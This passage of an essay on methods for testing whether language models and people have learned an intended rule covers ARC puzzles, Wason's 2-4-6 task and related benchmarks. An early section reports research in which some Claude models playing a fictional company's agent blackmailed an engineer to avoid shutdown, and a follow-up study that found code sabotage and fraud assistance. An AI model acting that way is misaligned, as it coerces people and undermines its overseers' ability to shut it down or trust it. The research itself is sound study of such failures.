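Once a tester finds a discriminating input, a developer can also train on similar inputs. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to get it wherever it was. In these cases the tester knew which feature to vary. When an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The agent's training gave no evidence about whether colour or shape mattered, so this result reveals its bias but doesn't show that it made a mistake.

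Anthropic met a similar problem when it tried to change how its Claude models behave. In earlier tests, some models playing an AI agent in a fictional company blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant always declined to act unethically. On three tests with this kind of temptation, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons for declining, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

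A rate of 1% is consistent both with a model that had learned to behave well and with one that had only learned to decline in scenarios like these, because the training and test scenarios were so similar. The researchers also used an automated audit that covered a wider range of situations, and this training brought no comparable improvement there. The audit could therefore reveal the narrower rule when the original test no longer could. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included scenarios like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

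In another training set, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave careful answers. The AI itself never faced temptation. Training on this set lowered misbehaviour on the original tests as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios had, with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better in the audit. The rule "decline in scenarios like these" can't explain this result, because the model had not trained on any such scenarios.

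The quality of the answers mattered as well as the change of situation. In a final step, Claude had rewritten the assistant's replies to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The result also doesn't rule out every narrow rule. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises an ethical dilemma might pass these tests and still do harm in a situation that doesn't look like one, so new scenarios are still needed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote some for a range of frontier models and found four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting with fraud.

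## Asking the learner to state the rule

An answer shows what a learner does with one input, while a stated rule covers the whole domain, so a tester can work out what it predicts for untried inputs. Asking for the rule can also reveal rival rules that the tester would not have thought of. If the tester marks both the answer and the rule as right or wrong, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Intended rule | Some other rule |
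|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The learner probably found the rule and applied it | A rival rule gave the right answer, or the learner described its rule badly |
| Wrong answer | The learner found the rule but misapplied it | The learner probably did not find the rule |

An ordinary test score counts both outcomes in the top row as successes and both in the bottom row as failures.

### Grading the rules behind ConceptARC answers

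Beger and colleagues used this approach with OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 480 ConceptARC test cases. In the main comparison, the models had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code. The people in the 2023 study had seen the tasks as pictures, and the researchers had collected a person's rule only when that person's grid was right.

One team member graded each rule against the designers' own, and a second checked the grade. A rule was "correct-intended" if it captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them all.

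In one task, the solver had to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This fitted the demonstrations because the upper shapes hide part of the bottom one, which lowers its density. For example, if a blue bar of five cells lies across the middle of a solid red square of 25 cells, red has 20 visible cells in a 25-cell rectangle, a density of 0.8. Blue has a density of 1, so the rule correctly picks red. If the bar is replaced with a blue plus sign, which fills five cells of a 3×3 rectangle, red's density is still 0.8 but blue's is 0.56, so the rule wrongly picks the shape on top.

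The graders marked Claude's rule correct-unintended. It would have given the right answer on the task's other test inputs, so scoring it on those as well would not have shown that it was unintended. In the task where Gemini deleted the first two shapes in order of size, o3 proposed deleting all the smallest shapes. The graders marked that rule incorrect because it did not fit every demonstration.

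The next table combines the grades with the grid scores. Each figure is a share of all 480 test cases.

| Outcome | o3, text | Claude, text | Gemini, text | o3, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right grid, intended rule | 55% | 44% | 44% | 20% |
| Right grid, unintended or incorrect rule | 21% | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| Wrong grid, intended rule | 2% | 13% | 2% | 20% |
| Wrong grid, unintended or incorrect rule | 21% | 26% | 36% | 45% |
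| Rule missing or unclear | 1% | 7% | 1% | 6% |

When the models received the grids as text, about 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Grading the rules also changes how the models compare. With text, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right and Claude 55.0%, but each stated the intended rule in about 57% of cases. Formatting mistakes lowered Claude's grid score by about four points. Gemini got more grids right than Claude (60.4%) but stated the intended rule less often (46%).

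The human figure is less certain than the others because about 19% of people's rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. The human share would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's, if all of those grids came from unintended or incorrect rules, and 9% if they were like the rest. People might also take more shortcuts if they had to read the grids as digits, which Beger and colleagues did not test. They reply that other researchers had used high scores on these same digit grids as evidence of humanlike abstraction, so the rules behind those scores matter regardless of how people would handle digits.

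With images, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. o3 stated it in 40.0% of cases but got only 29.2% of the grids right. Gemini's figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and Claude's were 14.4% and 6.9%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Without Python, which it used to analyse the pictures, o3 got only 5.6% of the image grids right. The grid score understated how often the models had found the intended rule from images, but overstated it for text.

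To check the grading, four people independently classified 192 of the rules. Pairs of graders agreed on 84.8% of them on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70. (Kappa is 0 if graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.) This agreement is high enough to support a large difference between groups, but a difference of two or three points could easily come from inconsistent grading.

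The researchers also ran each model three times on 48 of the cases, using text and no Python. The overall rates were stable, but a model's rule received the same grade in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of cases. One response is therefore weak evidence about which rule a model will use for a particular task. Across all its text runs on the full set, o3 stated the intended rule at least once in 86% of cases, far more than in any single run.

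Many of the unintended rules relied on the digits that stood for colours, so Beger and colleagues ran a preliminary test with the digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "?". They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks from the original ARC and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, twice in each format.

| Tasks | Digits, two runs | Symbols, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original ARC | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
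| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The puzzles were otherwise identical, so part of the model's score depended on the digits. Beger and colleagues suggest that training on ARC tasks had fitted the model to the usual format and that it may have been using numerical shortcuts. But the model may also be worse at reading rows of punctuation. Asking for rules in both formats would help separate these explanations, because a model that relied on the order of the digits should state different rules when there are no digits.

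### Whether an unintended rule is an error

A correct-unintended rule fits all the learner's evidence, so the learner has made no mistake in logic. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from the ones the designers intended, not as incorrect. Whether the difference matters depends on the outputs the rule gives for new inputs and on what the tester wants to know.

In a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete a magenta cell if it touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. The graders marked this rule as unintended because it used paths between cells instead of containment. But "connected to the edge" is close to a definition of "outside", and the rule may give the intended output on nearly every grid a designer would draw. The density rule received the same grade, although it would fail on any grid with a sparse shape on top of a stack.

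In the first section's terms, Gemini's rule may identify the intended one by output but not by procedure, whereas Claude's density rule identifies it by neither. Running each unintended rule on new inputs would therefore be a useful way to divide these rules further, and it would be fairly easy for tasks that exist as programs, like those in ConceptARC-100.

If the instructions specify the kind of rule to look for, or the learner can see what a person would see, a designer might also reasonably object that the learner should have known which rule was wanted. The objection is less reasonable when the format hides the intended feature and makes another one obvious, as when colours are written as digits.

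### Rules that a computer can run

If the learner writes its rule as a program, a computer can apply the program to every test input. This removes the need for graders and separates finding a rule from applying it.

*Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called SolverLearner. In one task, the model had to add two-digit numbers in an unknown base, using examples such as 76 + 76 = 174. In base 8, 6 + 6 is one eight and four units, so the last digit is 4 and the 1 carries over. Then 7 + 7 + 1 is one eight and seven units, which gives 174. In base 9 the last digit would be 3, so this one example is enough to identify the base. The table shows how often GPT-4 was right.

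| What GPT-4 had to do | Base 8 | Base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Add after being told the base, with no examples | 60.0% | 99.9% |
| Add using eight examples, without being told the base | 25.5% | 54.5% |
| Write a program from eight examples, for Python to run | 100% | 100% |

The third row shows that GPT-4 could work out the base, and the first shows that it had trouble adding in base 8 even when it knew the base. The second row alone therefore can't show whether GPT-4 had worked out the base. Cheng and colleagues concluded that applying rules was harder for these models than finding them.

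But the prompt had already stated that the task was addition in an unknown base, so GPT-4 had only a few rules to choose from. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the problem would be overwhelmingly complex without that restriction. Their conclusion also did not hold for every model. Claude 3 Sonnet's programs got every base-8 problem wrong, although the model was right 71% of the time when it was given the base and did the addition itself. A program can fail because of a bug as well as a wrong rule, so a tester should at least check whether the program reproduces the examples.

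An earlier study by Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, let the model revise its rules. In each of up to three rounds, GPT-4 proposed up to five rules, a program checked them against the examples, and GPT-4 then saw which examples the best rule had got wrong. One of the tasks was an invented language much like Lake and Baroni's. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 61.7% of the new instructions right but never got every instruction in a problem right. When a program applied GPT-4's revised rules, 93.3% of the answers were right, and every answer was right in 85% of the problems. But when GPT-4 applied the same rules itself, it solved almost no problems completely.

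The method did not help on small 5×5 versions of ARC puzzles, where rules run by a computer gave the right grid 18.7% of the time, compared with 33.1% when GPT-4 answered directly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of those puzzles depend more on matching patterns than on a rule that is easy to put into words.

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with lists of numbers. A typical rule turns [A, B, C] into [B+C, B+C, C]. They gave the model five examples, then asked it either to state the rule or to give the output for a new list. With lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 stated the rule correctly 44% of the time but gave the right output 79% of the time, compared with 41% and 68% for GPT-4o. The models did better when a test list was close to one of the examples. A learner might use a close example to guess the output without knowing the rule, which is called exemplar-based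 generalisation. For instance, if [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7], it might guess that [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7].

The gap alone doesn't show that the models answered without a rule, because a stated rule has to be right for every list and an answer for only one. A learner whose rule fails on a fifth of the lists will get about 80% of the answers right but no credit for its rule. To check whether the output task was just easier to guess, Li and colleagues altered one example so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's score fell from 50% to 13% for stating the rule and from 66% to 15% for giving the output. Both tasks therefore depended on the examples, though they may not be equally demanding.

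Whether models are better at finding rules or at applying them depends on the task. A program can do much better than a direct answer when the possible rules are few and familiar but tedious to carry out, as with number bases. Direct answers can do better when many rules are possible and the test inputs resemble the examples.

### Wrong examples and simple rules

So far, every example has been correct. If some may be wrong, the learner can no longer eliminate a rule for failing on a single example. It has to decide whether the rule or the example is wrong, and this requires a preference for simple rules.

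Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, and each example has a 10% chance of showing a random output instead of the right one. A simple rule fits nine examples out of ten, and a patched rule adds the tenth as an exception. The patched rule gives the tenth output a probability of about 0.9, while the simple rule gives it 0.1/100, or 0.001. The examples therefore favour the patched rule by about 900 to 1, or just under 10 bits, and a learner with no preference for simplicity would adopt it. But the exception adds about 20 bits to the rule's length, 13 to specify one input in 10,000 and 7 to specify one output in 100. If each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability, as in Solomonoff's scheme, the simple rule is still about 1,100 times as probable as the patched one after all ten examples.

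Qiu and colleagues observed that GPT-4 usually revised its rules by making small changes instead of starting again, so it could not recover from a first guess that was entirely wrong. In one task, its first rule was to remove the number 2 from a list. After seeing where this failed, it changed the rule to removing 6 if the list contained it, and otherwise removing 2. The study's procedure probably encouraged small changes, because it showed GPT-4 the failed examples and selected rules only by how many examples they fitted. It also gave the model no way to test a guess on inputs of its own, as players can in rule-guessing games.

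Simplicity again depends on the learner's vocabulary. In one of the grid puzzles, GPT-4 described the change cell by cell, with separate conditions for the neighbouring cells and the last row. A person wrote, "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it". This is short and clear to anyone who has played Tetris, but a list of conditions may be the shortest description for a learner that doesn't see the cells as a falling object.

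When Qiu and colleagues altered one of eight examples in another set of tasks, GPT-4's performance fell substantially, even with a warning that some examples might be wrong. People's performance also fell, but by less.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, checked whether models still solved the same problems when some examples were wrong. They showed each model ten examples and asked for a Python function, which counted as a solution only if it was right on all ten test inputs. One task used the Atbash cipher, which swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 Atbash problems when all the examples were correct. When one in ten was wrong, it again solved 65, but it failed 15 of the original 65 and solved 15 others.

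Li and colleagues interpret this as instability caused by the wrong examples, but some of it may be ordinary variation between runs. In the repeated ConceptARC runs, which used identical inputs, Gemini's three grids were all right or all wrong in only 73% of cases. Running each model twice on the correct examples would give a baseline. DeepSeek-R1's results on rules for lists are stronger evidence of harm. With one wrong example, it lost 25 of 250 problems and gained only six, which would be unlikely if the changes were random.

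### Whether more reasoning helps

In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported that models that reason at length before answering were worse at finding hidden rules in games than models that don't. They gave models short records of play in versions of chess, poker, dice and blackjack with some invented rules, and asked them to state the rules. For example, a chess piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally.

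Most models stated the ordinary rules correctly more than 90% of the time. For one of the invented chess rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the corresponding reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time. The most common error in the reasoning models' working was doing arithmetic on things that were not quantities, such as card suits. This made up 40% to 61% of the errors, depending on the game and the model. The models found more of the rules when given structured instructions, worked examples and a limit on the length of their reasoning.

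This is weak evidence that reasoning itself was responsible, because the study compared different models instead of switching reasoning on and off in the same one. The version of DeepSeek-R1 it tested had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o, one of the models compared, also graded the rules.

The ConceptARC results include a more direct comparison because Beger and colleagues ran o3 at two levels of reasoning effort. The figures below are from one run at each level, using text without Python.

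| o3's response | Low effort | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Right grid | 68% | 77% |
| Intended rule | 54% | 55% |
| Unintended rule that fitted | 21% | 28% |
| Incorrect rule | 25% | 17% |

With more reasoning, o3 produced fewer rules that failed the demonstrations and got more grids right, but it hardly stated the intended rule any more often. The extra reasoning seems to have gone mostly into finding some rule that fitted the demonstrations, which is consistent with the long, intricate rules graders sometimes saw. One such rule repeatedly trimmed rows and columns to their shortest repeating unit, when the intended rule was just to extract one copy of a pattern.

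### Stating a rule and acting on it

A learner may also have to use a rule to decide what to do. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with *Hero's Journey*, a set of text-adventure tasks. The player reads accounts of earlier warriors and must work out which weapon will defeat a new guardian, or which extra steps to take and when. The accounts always contain enough information to identify the intended rule among the kinds of rule the designers considered.

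The researchers measured how efficiently the player acted and, separately, how well it could state the rule. If trying every option would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

(n/t − 1)/(n − 1).

With four possible weapons, this is 1 for success on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second, 1/9 on the third and 0 on the fourth. Another language model graded the stated rules, and its grades agreed with two human raters' grades about as well as the raters' grades agreed with each other.

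In one task, the guardian's class determines the weapon, except that guardians with a particular role always require the same special weapon. Gemini 3.1 Flash had an overall efficiency of 0.60 on this task but scored zero for stating the rule. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.83 for efficiency and 0.42 for stating the rule, while people scored 0.78 and 1.00. The human figures come from only seven participants, who lost some efficiency by mistyping names or going to the wrong place.

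A player could be about as efficient as Gemini without knowing the full rule. Each version of the task tests one ordinary guardian and one exception. Suppose a player first uses the weapon that defeated another guardian of the same class and, if that fails, tries the others in random order. This player scores 1 on the ordinary guardian and an average of about 0.15 on the exception, or 0.57 overall. Gemini's score is close to that, so its actions are weak evidence that it had found the exception, even though it did much better than the 0.36 expected from trying weapons at random.

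Zheng and colleagues also varied how many informative accounts the player saw. On several tasks, two of the models became more efficient until they had enough accounts to identify the rule and improved little after that, as one would expect if they were using the rule. On another task, efficiency rose and then fell as the number of accounts increased, closely following the success rate expected from copying a weapon from the accounts.

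The opposite failure also occurred in a task where the guardian's class determined an extra action and its role determined when to perform it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 for stating the rule but only 0.03 for efficiency. Testers therefore have to observe an agent's actions to find out whether it will act on a rule.

### When the stated rule is not the one in use

A learner's stated rule may not be the one it used to produce its answers. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it. With text, the rule matched the grid in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model. This check rules out many careless or unrelated descriptions, but the rule and grid would also match if the model had worked out the grid during its reasoning and then written a rule to fit it.

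People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one on the far right. When asked why, they mentioned its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

A better check is to use discriminating inputs, on which the stated rule gives a different answer from competing rules. For Claude's density rule, the tester could put a plus sign on top of a solid square. If Claude picks the plus sign in several puzzles like this, it is probably using density or something very similar. If it picks the square, its stated rule was a poor description of what it does. The tester should give these puzzles in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier statement may follow it.

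A rule written as a program makes this check easier, since a computer can find such inputs and compare the program's outputs with the learner's direct answers. But the learner may use a different method from the program's when it answers directly. GPT-4 could write a perfect program for base-8 addition and still get most of the sums wrong.

### Rules that people can use but not state

A learner may also follow a rule without being able to state it. English speakers form plurals with an "s" sound in "cats", a "z" sound in "dogs" and an extra syllable in "buses". Most have never heard this rule stated, but they apply it to new words. Jean Berko showed in 1958 that even young children could often apply it to invented words, turning "wug" into "wugs".

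Psychologists have studied this with *artificial grammar learning*, which Arthur Reber introduced in the 1960s. The experimenter draws a diagram of points joined by arrows, with a letter on each arrow, and every path through the diagram spells out a legal string. People memorise some of these strings without being told that there are rules. The experimenter then tells them about the rules' existence, but not what the rules are, and asks them to sort new strings into legal and illegal ones. People do this better than chance but can usually say little about the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously learned the abstract structure of the grammar.

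Other researchers doubted that people had learned the grammar. Lee Brooks and John Vokey argued that people might judge a new string by its resemblance to the ones they had memorised. They varied resemblance and legality separately and found that both affected the judgements. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau argued in 1990 that knowing which pairs of letters can occur together could explain much of people's success. In their experiment, people who studied only pairs of letters later judged whole strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings.

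Reber's side could cite experiments in which people did better than chance on test strings made from a different set of letters, where none of the old letter pairs appeared. But people could also do this without knowing the grammar. A person who remembers MTTTV may notice that XRRRB has the same pattern of repeated letters and judge it by analogy.

Researchers separately dispute whether the knowledge is unconscious. In 1984 Don Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the part of each string that made it legal or illegal. The marks implied many small, imperfect rules, which were enough to account for how well people had sorted the strings. On this view, people could report what they knew, but they knew a set of fragments rather than the grammar the experimenter had asked about.

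A learner's failure to state the intended rule is only weak evidence that it has learned nothing general. A tester can also ask narrower questions, such as which part of an input makes it break the rule or what small change would fix it. Asking for the rule after the test, or asking only half of the learners, is safer because the request may change how they approach the task. Reber reported in 1976 that telling people to look for rules while they memorised strings made them worse at judging new ones, though later experiments did not always find this.

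## Letting the learner choose its own examples

In most of the tests so far, the tester chose the examples. If the learner can try its own inputs, its choices give further evidence about which rules it is considering, even if it can't put those rules into words.

Suppose a tester says that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and lets the learner try other sets of three. The table lists four rules that accept 2, 4, 6 and shows which of three other sets each rule accepts.

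| Hidden rule | 8, 10, 12 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Even numbers | yes | no | yes |
| Numbers that go up in equal steps | yes | yes | no |
| Even numbers that go up by two | yes | no | no |

All four rules accept 8, 10, 12, so trying it doesn't help distinguish them. The other two tries are discriminating inputs, and together they identify the rule because each rule gives a different pair of answers. A learner who is considering both the last rule and "increasing numbers" has a good reason to try 1, 2, 3, because the two rules give different answers for it. A learner who has thought only of the last rule has little reason to try it.

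A single choice can still mislead the tester. Someone who tries 8, 10, 12 may be checking a rival rule that isn't in the table, such as "numbers that add up to 12", and someone who tries 1, 2, 3 may have picked them at random. The tester therefore needs to know the learner's current guess and why the learner chose each try.

### Wason's 2-4-6 task

The psychologist Peter Wason ran this experiment in 1960. His hidden rule was the broadest in the table, any three numbers in increasing order. People proposed sets of three numbers, wrote down why they had chosen each set, and learned whether it fitted the rule. They could announce a rule whenever they liked and, if it was wrong, continue until they found the right one, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

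Only six of the 29 people were right the first time they announced a rule, although 21 found it in the end. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises how Wason explained the difference. He used people's written reasons to infer their guess at each point, then compared how many tries contradicted the guess with how many agreed with it. The six who were right at first averaged 1.79 contradicting tries for each agreeing one, and the others averaged 0.24. Among those who were wrong at first, the ratio was 0.50 for people whose second announcement was right and 0.19 for those who were wrong again.

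People often started with a guess like "even numbers that go up by two" and tried sets that fit it, such as 8, 10, 12. Each "yes" made them more confident, but the rule "increasing numbers" would have produced the same answers. Psychologists came to call this preference for testing examples that fit one's guess *confirmation bias*.

The ratios suggest that contradicting tries caused the success, but they can't show it, because Wason did not tell anyone which kind of try to make. People who think of more possible rules might both choose different tries and wait longer before announcing a rule. The highest ratio also comes from only six people.

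Someone with no rival rule in mind could still have found the mistake by luck. If they picked three numbers at random from 1 to 100, the numbers would be in increasing order about one time in six. The experimenter would have said "yes" to those sets, and nearly all of them contradict "even numbers that go up by two". Five random tries would have exposed the wrong guess about 59% of the time.

### When an agreeing try can refute the guess

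Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha objected in 1987 that trying cases that fit one's guess is not necessarily a bias. They called a try that fits the learner's guess a *positive test* and one that does not a *negative test*. Either kind can refute the guess, depending on how the guess and the hidden rule overlap. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the possible relations between guess and rule, which the next table illustrates with rules for three numbers.

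| Relation | Guess | Hidden rule | Positive test that refutes the guess | Negative test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess is correct | Increasing | Increasing | None | None |
| Guess is too narrow (Wason's case) | Even, going up by two | Increasing | None | 1, 2, 3 gets "yes" |
| Guess is too broad | Increasing | Even, going up by two | 1, 2, 3 gets "no" | None |
| Guess and rule partly overlap | Even | Increasing | 6, 4, 2 gets "no" | 1, 2, 3 gets "yes" |
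| Guess and rule share no cases | Decreasing | Increasing | 6, 4, 2 gets "no" | 1, 2, 3 gets "yes" |

The last row can't occur in Wason's experiment unless the learner makes a mistake, because 2, 4, 6 fits both the hidden rule and any sensible guess. In the second row, every set of even numbers that go up by two is also increasing, so a person with that guess could make positive tests for the full 45 minutes and never hear "no".

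A negative test does not always help either. If the same person tries 6, 4, 2, the answer is "no", which agrees with both the guess and the true rule. To refute the guess, the person has to find a triple that fits the true rule but not the guess, which is much easier with a particular broader rule in mind.

Wason's choice of rule therefore made positive testing look worse than it usually is. In everyday problems the rule often covers only a small share of the possible cases. Suppose that the guess and the rule each cover 1% of cases, and that half the cases that fit one also fit the other. A random positive test then has a 50% chance of refuting the guess. A random negative test has about a 0.5% chance, because only 0.5% of all cases fit the rule but not the guess. Someone looking for the cause of a rare disease would do better to examine people with the suspected cause than to examine everyone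 else.

Gold's learners could never discover from positive examples that a guess was too broad. Wason's participants had the opposite difficulty. A learner who tests only examples that fit its guess can discover that the guess is too broad, but not that it is too narrow.

### Language models and number rules

Jhaveri and colleagues turned Wason's experiment into a game for language models. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four different rules, one of which is the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "both positive and negative numbers" and "at least one multiple of three". In each of up to 45 rounds, the model gives a guess, tries three numbers and is told whether they fit the hidden rule. A language model translates each guess into a short program, and running that program on the next three numbers tried shows whether they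 were a positive or a negative test.

The researchers ran 80 games with each of eleven models. That total counts three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models twice, because the researchers ran them with and without reasoning before each response. A model succeeded if any of its guesses was right. This criterion is more generous than the one behind Wason's figure of six out of 29, which counts only the first announcement. The table shows some results from games without special instructions.

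| Model | Success | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | 6% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 33% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 |

Among both reasoning and non-reasoning models, those that used a higher proportion of negative tests succeeded more often, though the relationship was weaker among the non-reasoning models. But when the researchers turned on reasoning in a Qwen3 model, its success rate rose while its proportion of negative tests fell. So reasoning must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better guesses from the same answers.

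Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to reverse a property of its last try, so it might try decreasing numbers after increasing ones. *Dual-Goal* tells the model to find two rules, one for "DAX" sets and one for "MED" sets. The MED rule covers everything that the DAX rule excludes, but a try that fails the DAX rule is now an example of the other rule the model has to find.

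For the six models that reasoned, these instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. For the five that didn't, Think-in-Opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. An instruction that helps one learner consider alternatives may not help another.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from negative testing. With Think-in-Opposites, the success rate of Alibaba's QwQ-32B rose from 50% to 59%, but its ratio of negative to positive tests hardly changed (0.36 to 0.37). The instruction may have led it to choose more informative tests of both kinds, which wouldn't be visible in the ratio. For example, if the guess is "even numbers that go up by two", the sequences 6, 4, 2 and 1, 2, 3 both count as negative tests, but only 1, 2, 3 exposes the mistake.

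The researchers also trained models on responses produced under these instructions, so that the models would behave similarly without being reminded. The trained models did better on the *Blicket test*, in which the learner must work out which objects switch on a machine, and at correcting their own wrong answers in mathematics. The habit of looking for counterexamples can therefore carry over to problems that have little to do with number rules.

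### Starting from a guess that is too narrow

Another problem with the ratio is that a positive test is not always a sign of confirmation bias. Suppose the model guesses "all odd" and the hidden rule is "the middle number is the largest". The guess and the rule partly overlap, so the model could refute its guess with a positive test such as 9, 7, 5, which fits the guess but not the rule. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules were generally broad, but they did not check how each guess related to the hidden rule.

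FalsifyBench uses words to control this relation more closely. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animals", but the first three examples all come from a narrower one, such as "vertebrates". In one game they are a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a seabird) and a tarsier. A player who guesses "vertebrates" will find that every set of three vertebrates fits. To discover the mistake, the player has to try invertebrates, such as an ant, a crab and a snail. Models are also less likely to have already seen this word puzzle than Wason's famous original.

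Bertolazzi and colleagues gave 100 of these games to 12 models, with a limit of 20 turns. Two OpenAI models did best. GPT-5.2-Chat found the hidden category in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. GPT-5-Nano, a small model, found it in only 12% despite using extended reasoning.

Positive tests made up 27.3% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. In a comparison of individual games that allowed for differences between models, going from no positive tests to only positive tests multiplied the odds of success by 0.016. A player with a 50% chance of success using no positive tests would have a chance of about 1.6% using only positive tests.

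Each model also played the host who answered the player's questions, so wrong answers might have caused some failures. A human checked a sample of the answers and found that most models were correct 85% to 95% of the time. Errors in the sample had no clear effect on success once the researchers accounted for the player's tests.

The strong link between positive testing and failure is partly a product of the design. The researchers built the games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow, and only a negative test can refute a guess that is too narrow. A model that made negative tests out of habit, without considering how its guess might be wrong, would also do well. A designer could detect such a model by adding games in which the natural first guess is too broad. For instance, if the hidden rule is "flightless birds" and the examples are a penguin, an ostrich and an emu, a player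 who guesses "birds" can find the mistake with a positive test, such as a robin, a sparrow and an eagle. A player who considers rival rules should switch between positive and negative tests to suit the game.

Jhaveri and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and Bertolazzi and colleagues tested models from 2025 and early 2026, so the scores are poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Bertolazzi and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Louapre, which used a rule-guessing card game and related each model's performance to humanlike traits in how it played.

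### Games without instructions

In all of these games, the learner knows that it is looking for a rule that sorts cases into two groups. The ARC Prize Foundation removed even this information from the version of ARC it launched in March 2026. The player receives no instructions and has to work out both how each game works and what counts as winning (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

A game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and then sees the new grid. Each move is therefore an example the player has chosen, with the old grid and the action as input and the new grid as output. The grid changes only when the player acts, so the player doesn't need quick reactions. Games have several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine mechanics from earlier ones.

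The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, such as pictures of keys, so that players would have to rely on basic ideas about objects, space and movement. They also had programs play at random, and accepted a level only if random play would win it less than once in 10,000 attempts. First levels were exempt, and a player may sometimes win those by luck. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of the ten had completed.

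Winning slowly earns little credit. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the model needs a, the model's score for that level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. The human figure is the median among the people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. In practice, the official runs stop a model when it reaches five times the human figure, which would be worth 4%.

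Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches people on the first three levels but can't complete the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%.

Very different players can get the same total. One that matches people on the first level of every five-level game and then gets stuck scores 1/15, or 6.7%, and may have learned very little. Another could complete every level with 3.9 times as many actions as people need and also score 6.7%, even though it learned enough about every game to win it. Judging whether a model found the rules therefore requires looking at which levels it completed as well as its total.

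Completing a level also does not show that a model understands it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a review of recorded games, describes cases in which a model won a level without learning how the game worked, and others in which it correctly saw what an action did but drew a false general rule from it. The first failure resembles reaching a correct answer with a rival rule, and it may not become apparent until the next level.

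### From less than 1% to 100%

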